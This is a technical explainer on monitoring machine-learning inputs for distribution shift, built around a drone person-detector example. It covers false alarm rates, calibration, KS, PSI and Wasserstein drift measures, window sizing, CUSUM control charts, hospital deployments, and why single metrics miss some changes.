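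Whether a monitor should reject inputs that fall in a gap depends on the metric. A network that has learned to find people from 25 and 45 m might also do well at 33 m, since a person's size in the image is between two sizes it was trained on. In that case, the bin rule's alarm is a nuisance. In the collision-avoidance example, the gap contained the most dangerous situations, and accepting them without any training data would be hard to defend. The bin rule at least alerts engineers to the gap, so they can test the model there or collect more images.

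### How a low rate becomes many alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% per metric sounds low, but monitors usually check several metrics. One option that Torens and colleagues give is to reject an image if any one of its metrics is out of range. With four independent metrics, each cut at 1%, an in-distribution image passes all the checks with a probability of 0.99⁴, so the combined false alarm rate is

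1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

Image metrics are rarely independent. If four metrics each reject 1% of images, the combined rate is 1% when they all reject the same images and 4% when no image fails more than one check. Engineers who want a combined rate of at most 1% can set each metric's cutoff to reject 0.25%, which works however the metrics are related. This is called a Bonferroni correction. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) applied it to three statistical tests that compared batches of new data with reference data over 30 days. The correction greatly reduced false alarms but also made the tests less sensitive to real changes.

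The DLR network processes up to 15 camera frames a second, or 54,000 an hour. At that speed, even a combined false alarm rate of 1% would mean 540 false alarms an hour, and 3.9% would mean more than 2,100.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* recommends choosing the false alarm rate based on the number of alerts an operator can handle. If that is one an hour and the detector checks 54,000 images an hour, the rate has to be 1/54,000, or about 0.002%. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 53,999 calibration images. A fitted beta distribution will give a threshold from far fewer images, but only by extrapolating to values rarer than any in the data.

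Too many alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) describes a detector for abnormal behaviour in safety-critical software. The detector has to handle thousands of events a second, and the paper notes that even a very low false alarm rate then produces many alarms, and that people learn to ignore warnings, including the serious ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

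The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm. An operator who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is OOD, and the monitor catches 95% of those and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are OOD and the monitor rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate, then

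share of alarms that are real = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Detecting more OOD frames would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every OOD frame, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. To raise that share to 50%, the engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

People often neglect how rare an event is when they interpret a positive result. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which is about using images to find damage in structures, describes this as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, arguing that an intrusion detector is effective only if its false alarm rate is very low. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100,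 with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

The problem can be easy to miss in testing, because test sets usually contain far more abnormal cases than real operation does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector for failed runs by AI agents on data in which 87% of the runs were failures, and at least 97% of the detector's alarms were correct. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 63% of failures. At that rate, 25% of its alarms would be correct if only 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

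Results for published OOD detectors can be misread in the same way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors used with reinforcement learning, notes that benchmarks commonly report the false alarm rate at the threshold where a detector catches 95% of the anomalies. If 1 frame in 1,000 is OOD, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real even at a seemingly low false alarm rate of 5%.

The formula treats every frame separately, which is too pessimistic in one respect. OOD frames tend to come in long runs, because tape or dirt on a lens affects every image until somebody removes it. Several hundred alarms in a row therefore deserve attention, even though an isolated alarm is weak evidence. This is one reason to compare groups of inputs with the histogram as well as single inputs.

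### Ten thousand frames from ten flights

All the false alarm rates so far rely on the assumption that the training images and the new input are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not. A drone flying at 5 m/s moves 33 cm between frames at 15 frames a second, so each image has nearly the same altitude, brightness and background as the one before.

The DLR test flights show how little variety a large collection can contain. The team recorded 6,993 images on only 12 flights, each with one main altitude. Seven flights were at 40 m, two at 20 m, and one each at 10, 15 and 80 m. A histogram of those altitudes would have a few tall spikes, and another thousand images at 40 m would add no information about 30 or 50 m.

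Suppose engineers use the range rule with 10,000 frames from 10 flights, each at its own constant altitude. The flights are exchangeable but the frames are not, so the chance that the next flight is higher or lower than all the others is 2/11, or 18%. If it is, the monitor will reject every frame of that flight. If the frames were exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm would be 2/10,001, or 0.02%.

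Most metrics vary somewhat during a flight, so the truth is usually between these extremes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where. If each flight has m frames and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same flight, then n frames determine an average about as precisely as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 frames per flight, 10,000 frames are worth about 99 if ρ is 0.1, 20 if it is 0.5 and 11 if it is 0.9. Sampling the video more often doesn't help much, whereas adding flights does.

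Dependence also makes false alarms come in bursts. An average of 540 an hour could mean that a flight has a one-second burst every 100 seconds, or that most flights have no alarms and a few have thousands. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a pilot.

### When to hold data back

The range rule needs no separate calibration set because the training values and the new value play the same role in the argument behind it. The engineers can therefore use every image they have. They can also do so with a score fixed before they look at the data, such as one that ranks the darkest images as the most unusual.

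A calibration set becomes necessary when the score is computed from the training data, as a bin count is. Each training image adds one to the count of its own bin, so only new images can fall in an empty bin. Suppose the engineers use very narrow bins and reject only inputs whose bin is empty. The false alarm rate measured on the training images will be zero, whatever the rate on new in-distribution images. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate on new images is the number of bins that hold exactly one image divided by the total number of images. If 40 bins hold a single image and there are 1,000 images, about 4% of new in-distribution images will fall in empty bins. With the 5 m bins of the altitude example, the difference between the two rates would be negligible.

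*ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to assess computer-generated designs, requires the training that produces the score to be independent of the calibration data. For a histogram, this means the calibration images must not contribute to the counts. If the engineers also tried several bin widths and kept the one with the fewest false alarms, they need calibration images that were not used in that choice either.

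Even with a proper calibration set, the false alarm rate can exceed its target by chance. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, but each team has only one. Suppose a team has 99 calibration images and aims for a 1% false alarm rate, so it rejects any input that scores no higher than the lowest-scoring image. The true rate will be above 2% if all 99 images happen to miss the lowest-scoring 2% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 images, the probability of exceeding 2% falls below 1%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the monitor may then detect fewer real outliers.

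Bad images in the calibration set cause the opposite error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers among the reference data make conformal p-values conservative, so the monitor rejects too few inputs. If 20 of 999 calibration images are completely black because someone left the lens cap on, a new black image has a p-value of at least 21/1,000, and a monitor with ε at 1% accepts it.

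Christensen and colleagues merge almost identical records before constructing the region of accepted inputs, because a repeated observation gives no evidence about other conditions. They do not merge records in the calibration set, because its records have to occur as often as they would in operation.

For video, engineers should divide the data by flight, not by frame. If they assign frames at random, almost every calibration frame has a near-copy in the training histogram, and the measured false alarm rate will be lower than the rate on a new flight. To get a guarantee for whole flights, they can give each calibration flight a single score, such as that of its most unusual frame, and calculate the p-value from these scores. The minimum size of 1/ε − 1 then applies to flights, so a false alarm in at most 1% of normal flights requires at least 99 calibration flights. With 10, the lowest rate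 they can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

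## How can a stream of inputs be compared with the training histogram?

A stream of inputs can drift away from the training data even if every input looks normal. In the altitude example, all the training images came from between 20 and 50 m. Suppose the drone's operators gradually fly higher within that range, until the share of frames from above 40 m has risen from 28% to 42%. Every 5 m bin holds at least 6% of the training images, so a monitor with a 1% cut-off still accepts every frame. But people cover fewer pixels when seen from higher up, so the detector may miss more of them.

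To detect a change in the inputs, engineers compare the histogram of a window of recent inputs with the training histogram. They need a measure of how far apart the two histograms are and a threshold for raising an alarm.

### Three ways to measure the difference

This table compares the training images with the frames from the higher flights. The cumulative columns give the share of images in each bin and all lower bins combined.

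| Altitude | Training | Operation | Cumulative, training | Cumulative, operation | Gap | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| 25–30 m | 14% | 8% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 30–35 m | 24% | 18% | 44% | 28% | 0.16 | 0.017 |
| 35–40 m | 28% | 30% | 72% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 40–45 m | 19% | 26% | 91% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 45–50 m | 9% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.040 |

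The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, then

KS = max |F_training(x) − F_window(x)|

Here it is 0.16, because 44% of the training images but only 28% of the new frames were taken below 35 m. The histogram shows the gap only at the bin edges, and the gap may be larger between them, so the same calculation on the individual altitudes would give 0.16 or slightly more.

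The population stability index (PSI) adds up a term for each bin. If p is the bin's share of the training images and q its share of the window, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

The terms in the last column add up to about 0.16. That this matches the KS distance is a coincidence.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. It equals the area between the two cumulative curves. With bins of equal width, this is the bin width times the sum of the gaps between the curves, here 5 m × 0.51 = 2.55 m. The drift in this example is entirely upwards, so 2.55 m is also the difference between the two average altitudes.

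Each measure is sensitive to different changes. PSI emphasises relative changes in small bins. The lowest bin lost only 4 percentage points, but that was two-thirds of its share, so it contributes twice as much to PSI as the 40–45 m bin, which gained 7 points.

PSI also ignores the order of the bins, as *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* notes. Suppose the training images were spread evenly over five bins from 20 to 45 m, and half of the images in the lowest bin then moved to another one:

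| Destination | KS | PSI | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next bin up | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5 m |
| Highest bin | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2 m |

Only the Wasserstein distance reflects how far the images' metric values moved, but PSI also works for categories that have no order, such as camera models.

The KS distance is weak at detecting changes in the tails. If 3% of the frames came from 100 m, the KS distance could rise by at most 0.03. A monitor for single inputs would reject those frames, so it complements the KS distance. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is too sensitive to extreme values. One faulty reading of 10,000 m in a window of 100 frames adds about 100 m to it.

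### How large should the window be?

A window's histogram differs somewhat from the training histogram even if nothing has changed, because it contains only a sample of inputs. The KS test takes this into account. With n training values and m values in the window, a distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

If both sets came from the same distribution, chance alone would produce a distance above the threshold in about 5% of windows. With 1,000 training values, the threshold is 0.197 for a window of 50 frames and 0.142 for a window of 100. A distance of 0.16 is therefore significant with 100 frames but not with 50.

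The formula assumes a continuous metric. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* that the correct threshold for binned data depends on the share of training data in each bin. The standard threshold is too cautious for binned data, so it is better to use the individual altitudes when they are available.

The shares in a window of drifted frames will rarely match the table exactly. If the frames are independent, the test detects this drift roughly 40% of the time with a window of 50 frames, 70% with 100 and over 95% with 200.

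Larger windows take longer to fill with new frames, however. Suppose the altitudes change suddenly and the window always holds the latest m frames. When half of them are new, the distance is only about 0.08. Ignoring chance variation, the delay is as follows:

| Window | Significance threshold | Frames until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.197 | not detected |
| 100 | 0.142 | 89 |
| 200 | 0.105 | 132 |
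| 1,000 | 0.061 | 380 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | about 2,800 |

The larger windows can detect smaller changes, but they take longer to detect this one. Engineers can run a short window to detect sudden, large changes and a long one to detect slow, small changes. Each window then needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate the same.

Baier and Dragiev, in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the same trade-off with the Wasserstein distance. They simulated a metric with an average of 100 and a variance of 10, drew 10,000 training values, and compared them with windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 new values. The smallest window often gave large distances although nothing had changed. When they lowered the average to 90, the distance for the largest window was slow to rise. They recommend the smallest window for which the distance stays low on data from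 the training distribution. Distances on such data are also a practical basis for choosing a threshold, because the Wasserstein distance is in the units of the metric and no single threshold suits every metric.

Very large windows also cause a problem, since they make the test sensitive to real changes that are too small to matter. With a million training values and a million new ones, the KS threshold is about 0.002. In the altitude example, flying just 5 cm higher would be enough to exceed it.

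Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the change exceeds a tolerance, rather than whether anything has changed. Engineers might allow each bin's share to differ from its training share by up to 5 percentage points. The test then raises an alarm only if the window gives good evidence of a larger change. In the altitude example, the two highest bins each gained 7 points, so a large enough window would trigger an alarm, but the 5 cm change would not. The method requires a tolerance no larger than the smallest training share, which is 6% here.

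### PSI's customary cut-offs

Many users of PSI skip significance tests and apply two fixed cut-offs. They take no action below 0.10, investigate from 0.10 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. By this rule, they would investigate the altitude drift.

The cut-offs come from banking, where lenders check whether current borrowers resemble those whose data they used to build a credit model. Potgieter and colleagues trace the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who presented the numbers in an example. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or missed changes.

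Both depend heavily on the window size, m. If nothing has changed and the training shares are known exactly, m × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. The average PSI is then about (bins − 1) / m. With six bins, this is 0.10 for a window of 50 frames, which reaches the first cut-off even though nothing has changed, and 0.005 for a window of 1,000. The threshold for significance at the 5% level falls from 0.22 with 50 frames to 0.11 with 100 and 0.011 with 1,000. More bins raise the threshold, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes.

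Potgieter and colleagues measured the effect on a million simulated data sets per setting. With 50 values, ten equal bins and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of cases. With five bins, it did so in 2.3%. When they simulated a moderate change, with a true PSI of 0.1, the estimate reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases with 500 values and ten bins. An accurate estimate of 0.1 is below 0.25, so this result is a failure to detect the change, as they count it, only if a change of that size harms the model.

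A more basic problem is that an empty bin makes PSI infinite, because q is zero and the formula contains its logarithm. This happens easily with small windows. At the new altitudes, only 2% of frames come from the lowest bin, so 36% of windows of 50 independent frames contain none from it. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 simulated values with samples of 50 to 1,000 others, using a standard rule to set the bins. PSI could be calculated in only 4 of 1,800 comparisons. Many of the simulated changes were large, which made empty bins more likely, but the results show how easily PSI fails when software chooses the bins automatically.

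The paper's remedy is to add a small constant inside the logarithm:

Σ (q − p) · ln((q + 1/N) / (p + 1/N))

where N is the number of training and new values together. The result is always finite, but an empty bin can still dominate it. With 1,000 training images and a window of 50, an empty lowest bin contributes 0.25 on its own, compared with 0.044 when its share is 2%. Potgieter and colleagues instead define PSI so that bins with no new values contribute nothing, which makes the disappearance of a whole group of inputs invisible in that bin's term. Anyone comparing PSI values from two software packages should check which remedy each one uses.

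Merging small bins is usually better. For example, merging the two lowest bins gives one that holds 20% of the training images and 10% of the new frames, and the chance that a window of 50 new frames has none in that bin falls to 0.5%.

### Why consecutive frames fail the test

The KS test and the chi-squared threshold for PSI both assume independent inputs. Consecutive video frames are so strongly dependent that the tests can be useless.

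At 15 frames a second, a window of 100 frames lasts less than seven seconds. If a drone cruises at 42 m during that time, all 100 frames fall in the 40–45 m bin, whereas 72% of the training images came from below 40 m. The KS distance is then at least 0.72, about five times the threshold, even though the flight is normal.

Engineers can instead fill the window with one frame from each of 100 flights. The frames are then much closer to independent, but detection may take weeks. Engineers can also calibrate by flight, as for single inputs, using each flight's KS distance from the training histogram as its score.

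Calibration keeps false alarms rare, but it can't add information that the inputs lack. If normal flights stay at one altitude and often have distances of 0.7, a single flight gives a monitor calibrated on them little chance of detecting a general drift of 0.16.

Daily cycles cause a similar problem. An hour of early-morning images is darker than a training set collected throughout the day. Baier and Dragiev describe an equivalent problem at a payment company, where the number of transactions per hour varies over the day. They recommend comparing new data only with training data from the same time of day. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves less training data for each.

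Even if the frames are independent, a 5% significance level is too loose for continuous use. An hour contains 540 separate windows of 100 frames, and about 27 of them would trigger false alarms.

### Control charts

Factories often use control charts to check a process repeatedly without constant false alarms. A control chart plots a summary of each batch, such as its average, over time and marks the summary's normal range. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while minimising the delay in detecting important changes.

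The simplest kind has limits three standard deviations (3σ) above and below the normal average. In the altitude example, the training images average 35.9 m, with a standard deviation of 6.7 m. The average of 25 independent frames has a standard deviation of 6.7 / √25 = 1.34 m, so the limits for batches of 25 are about 31.9 and 39.9 m.

After the drift, the average altitude is 38.4 m, which is still inside the limits. Only about one batch in eight exceeds the upper limit, so the chart takes about eight batches on average to detect the drift.

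A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster because it adds up small deviations. For upward changes, the running sum after batch i is

S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + x(i) − μ − k)

where x(i) is the batch average, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum tracks downward changes. Common choices are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the plotted values. For batches of 25 altitudes, k is about 0.7 m and h about 5.4 m:

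| Batch average | Average − μ − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 m | −0.1 | 0 |
| 35.1 m | −1.5 | 0 |
| 38.4 m | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 37.9 m | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 39.1 m | 2.5 | 5.6 (alarm) |

None of these batches is outside the 3σ limits, but three high ones in a row are enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm. This faster detection comes with more false alarms. If the batch averages are independent and normally distributed, a 3σ chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 batches and a CUSUM chart with these settings about once in 170. Raising h to 5σ reduces the CUSUM chart's rate to about once in 465, and the chart still detects the altitude drift in an average of about four batches.

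An average can stay the same while the histogram changes. If the drone split its time between 25 and 47 m, its average altitude would still be close to normal. Engineers can instead chart each batch's KS or Wasserstein distance from the training data, but they should then set the limits using the distances of normal batches.

### Experiments on images

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran the best-known experiment on window size. They altered two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, by adding noise to some images, rotating some, or removing examples of one class. They then tested whether various methods could detect the change at the 5% significance level from between 10 and 10,000 images, repeating each test on five random splits of the data.

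The best method overall ran each image through a classifier and applied a KS test to each of its ten output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected the following shares of the changes:

| Images | All changes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

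A hundred images were usually enough to detect large changes, but even 10,000 revealed only about half of the small ones. Tests on 100 images detected only 25% of changes that affected 10% of the images. Separate KS tests of each number did about as well as a more complicated test of all the numbers together, which is encouraging for monitors that track several scalar metrics. However, none of the methods used a simple summary such as average brightness, and the best one relied on the model's outputs, so it was not strictly an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor.

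Some of the detected changes were harmless. In the original collection of digits, the unaltered test set already differed from the training set because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In another collection, the classifier remained accurate on objects photographed from new angles, although the tests clearly detected the difference. Rabanser and colleagues left streams of correlated inputs to future work.

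In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues tried the same approach on 6,131 photographs of car parts from a press shop. They simulated six camera faults, including blur, noise and bad lighting. The tests detected Gaussian blur with 50 images, but did not detect overexposure with 500 (p = 0.55) and did with 600 (p = 0.02). The sudden drop in p suggests that chance played a part, so 600 is a rough guide to the window size. Average brightness might have detected overexposure with far fewer images, since it measures the affected property directly, but they did not test it.

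SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses such distances to decide whether to trust a model. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how the software collects operational inputs in a buffer and compares them with the training data using distances based on cumulative shares. It estimates p-values by repeatedly resampling the data. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's decisions, and if it is too large, an operator has to intervene. In the original work, larger distances were associated with lower accuracy, which supports using distance as a warning sign. However, the harmless changes in *Failing Loudly* show that this relationship does not always hold.

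Later researchers applied SafeML to traffic signs, robots and drone inspections of wind turbines, and extended it to regression and time series. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) adds that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method.

### Monitoring in hospitals

Control charts are well suited to hospitals because medical models process a steady stream of images over months. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a hospital that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. A neural network turned each image into a list of features, and the software used a single number to measure how similar these were to the average features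 of the training images.

In the first experiment, the normal images were horizontal slices from CT scans. Slices in other directions made up 0–1% of the images in the first month and 3–5% in the second. A 3σ chart of the daily averages raised its first alarm on day 34, and most later days were back inside the limits. A CUSUM chart detected the change within two days. In the second experiment, the share of other kinds of medical images in a stream of chest X-rays rose from 0–1% to 2–4%. The CUSUM chart detected this on the first day, while the 3σ chart again performed poorly.

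The choice of k affected the delay. In an earlier version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) list delays of two to four days for the CT change as k rises from 0.10 to 0.75, with no false alarms. But when they mixed children's X-rays into a stream from adults, the CUSUM chart raised several false alarms before the change. These were simulations with sudden changes, so they provide little evidence of how well the charts would work with the slow cycles of a real hospital.

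Zamzmi and colleagues found the simplest metrics inadequate for telling chest X-rays from other medical images. They tried the average, standard deviation and shape of the pixel histogram, as well as texture metrics from co-occurrence tables. A control chart can make small changes in a metric easier to detect, but it can't help if the metric doesn't change.

Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, used control charts to monitor a model that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. The charts tracked the model's outlines, not its input images, and in six months they flagged 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift.

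In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for chest X-ray software on past images from two British hospital trusts. At the one site with results for input monitoring, the monitor flagged a small share of images, mostly because of quality problems that staff could correct. It also kept CUSUM charts of the software's findings. For each finding, the team simulated 5,000 streams without drift and set the alarm threshold at the level that about 5% of them crossed at some point. This controls the false alarm rate over a whole monitoring period, not just for one batch.

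The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging models, which process more than 10,000 cases a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic's weekly checks on scanner settings and patient data, which include control charts, KS tests and chi-squared tests. The system also alerts staff when a setting falls outside its previously observed range or a new scanner model appears. Two of the reported problems showed up in a simpler metric, the weekly case count, which fell to zero for two models. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the model. Comparing histograms cannot reveal this kind of fault, because there are no new inputs to compare.

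### Text sent to language models

The same distances work for text once software reduces each message to a number, such as its length or the share of its characters outside the Latin alphabet. Suppose a company tests a language model on customer questions of 10 to 300 words, and most are under 50. If a new email feature forwards whole conversations, many messages may be 200 words long. Each is within the tested range, but the KS distance for length will rise sharply.

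Text lengths are usually uneven, with many short messages and a few enormous ones. The Wasserstein distance can then depend mostly on a handful of pasted documents, so it helps to use the logarithm of the length. Engineers should also measure the customer's text separately from any fixed instructions the company adds, because editing those instructions would otherwise change the length of every input at once and trigger an alarm.

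Messages from one conversation are related, like frames from one flight, so a window should contain only one message from each conversation. Even then, the histogram will not change if customers stop asking about deliveries and start asking for medical advice in messages of the same length, because length does not measure meaning.

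## What changes does a single number miss?

A single number misses any change that leaves its value in the normal range. For example, a monitor that checks only brightness cannot distinguish an image of a street from an equally bright image of a runway. Engineers accept this limitation because they cannot make a useful histogram of whole images.

### Why whole images don't fit in a histogram

A histogram of 512 by 512 colour images would need bins for each of the 786,432 numbers in an image. Even two bins per number would give 2^786,432 cells. Each training image would almost certainly have a cell to itself, and practically every new image would fall in an empty cell. The monitor would reject such an image even if it were normal.

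A histogram can have more cells than there are training images even when only 13 numbers describe each image. If engineers divided each number's range into two bins, the histogram would have 8,192 cells, so a training set of 8,000 images could not fill them all.

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Making the cells larger doesn't solve it, because inputs in the same cell may then have little in common. If ten independent numbers are each spread evenly over their range, a cell that holds 1% of the data has to span 63% of every range (0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01).

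Cima and colleagues point out that the images a camera could take over Switzerland under a system's operating conditions are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, and that it is hard to define the boundaries of that part.

### What a match proves

Cima and colleagues therefore map the inputs to a smaller space, of which a single metric is the simplest case. Their argument has four steps:

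1. A metric π gives each input x a value π(x), and different inputs can have the same value.
2. If the inputs are independent draws from the intended distribution, their values are independent draws from the corresponding distribution of values.
3. If the values do not follow that distribution, the inputs therefore do not follow the intended one.
4. If the values do follow it, the inputs may still come from a different distribution.

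If two distributions of images are identical, their brightness histograms are identical too, because each bin's probability is the total probability of the images whose brightness falls in it. Different distributions can also have the same histogram, because a histogram gives only the total for each bin, not which images make it up.

Many images can share the same metric value. For example, more than 11 million different four-pixel greyscale images have an average pixel value of exactly 127.5.

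A match is more reassuring when the metric preserves more information. Cima and colleagues note that engineers can measure how much information some learned summaries preserve. For example, an autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image indicates how much was lost. An image rebuilt from a single brightness value would be a plain grey rectangle.

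However, it is hard to determine which values an autoencoder's learned numbers can take and how common each should be. For altitude, engineers know the possible values and can often specify their distribution.

### Upside-down and shuffled images

Turning an image upside down leaves all four of the DLR team's image metrics unchanged. Three of them don't depend on how the pixels are arranged. The fourth counts edges using a Laplace filter, which gives the pixels above and below the same weight, so the count stays the same.

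An upside-down image is harmless for a drone camera that points straight down, because the drone would see the same picture if it flew in the opposite direction. It is a problem for a runway detector, because the sky would be at the bottom of the image, unlike in any normal approach, and a monitor with these four metrics would still accept it. A separate brightness histogram for the top half of the image would probably reveal the problem, since the sky is usually brighter than the ground.

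Shuffling an image's pixels makes it look like television static, but only the edge metric changes. For example, if the left half of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image is black and the right half is white, the filter detects edges only along the line where the halves meet, which is 0.1% of the pixels. After shuffling, it detects edges at about 47% of the pixels, because almost every black pixel then has a white neighbour.

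### New objects in a normal-looking image

Semantic shift is harder to detect than covariate shift because new content often affects only a few pixels. *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD* (Keser et al.) gives fog as an example of covariate shift for a self-driving car, and animals missing from the training data as an example of semantic shift. A distant deer changes only a small patch of the image, while fog changes most of it.

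The DLR detector uses images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million in total. In the earlier example, a person seen from 50 m covers 64 of them. If those pixels are 100 grey levels darker than the concrete around them, the average for the whole image falls by

64 × 100 / 1,228,800 = 0.005 grey levels

A passing cloud would change the average brightness much more. You can't tell from average brightness whether the image contains a person, let alone whether the figure on the pad is a person or an unfamiliar animal.

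New content does sometimes change a simple metric. If the drone left its airfield for a city, the edge metric would probably rise, because streets and houses have more edges than concrete. But this depends on the scene, and a large car park might have about as many edges as the airfield.

Learned detectors can have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether a detector could use its internal features to recognise dogs as out-of-distribution (OOD). They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random normal one. The detector scored 0.537, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, because the training task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

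A larger experiment used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the features that best revealed a particular set of OOD images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set made detection worse on others. Engineers choosing scalar metrics have a similar problem, since the best choice depends on changes they haven't yet seen.

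An attacker can also make a network give a wrong output by changing an image too slightly for people to see. Such changes hardly affect simple metrics.

### Known faults and unforeseen ones

A test that works in only one direction is still useful if the likely faults are known to change a metric. Darkness lowers brightness, fog lowers contrast and saturation, and a dirty lens removes edges. On the DLR flight with tape over the lens, the edge metric never exceeded 0.01, and on the other flights it never fell below 0.1, so any threshold between those values would have separated the taped flight from the others. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) describes a model of image quality meant to stop machines such as automated farm vehicles from missing obstacles in bad weather.

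For faults like these, a match is also informative. Suppose the lens is dirty on 1% of flights, and the monitor detects this 95% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. If a flight passes the check, the probability that its lens is dirty falls from 1% to about 0.05%.

Suppose another fault is just as common but has no effect on the metric. The monitor rejects 1% of flights with this fault, just as it rejects 1% of normal flights. If a flight passes, the probability that it has the fault is still 1%.

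Engineers may not think of every fault. For example, a software update might swap the red and blue values of every pixel. Saturation would stay the same, because it depends only on a pixel's largest and smallest colour values. Over grey concrete, where red and blue are nearly equal, the other three metrics would barely change either. But a red coat would turn blue, and a network that relied on colour might miss the person wearing it.

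A camera could also freeze and keep sending its last frame. That frame is a normal image, so comparing single images with the training data cannot reveal the fault. The detector would miss anyone who walked onto the landing pad after the freeze. Checking whether consecutive frames are identical would catch the fault, but someone has to anticipate it to add that check.

Learned detectors tuned on sample OOD images have a similar problem. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the sample set chosen, and that this set may not represent the inputs that occur in operation. A monitor that passes tests with tape and fog may therefore do much worse on an untested fault.

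### Why no metric detects every change

A better metric cannot remove the problem entirely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for any metric there are OOD inputs it detects no better than chance. Their proof assumes that different inputs can share the same metric value, at least for some values that occur with non-zero probability, as is clearly the case with brightness.

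The proof constructs a new distribution in which each value of the metric is as common as before, but the inputs that have that value are different. Turning every runway image upside down does this for brightness. A brightness monitor with a 1% false alarm rate also rejects 1% of the upside-down images, and changing the threshold changes both rates equally. Larger windows don't help, because the brightness histogram is identical. All four DLR metrics together would fail to detect the upside-down images for the same reason.

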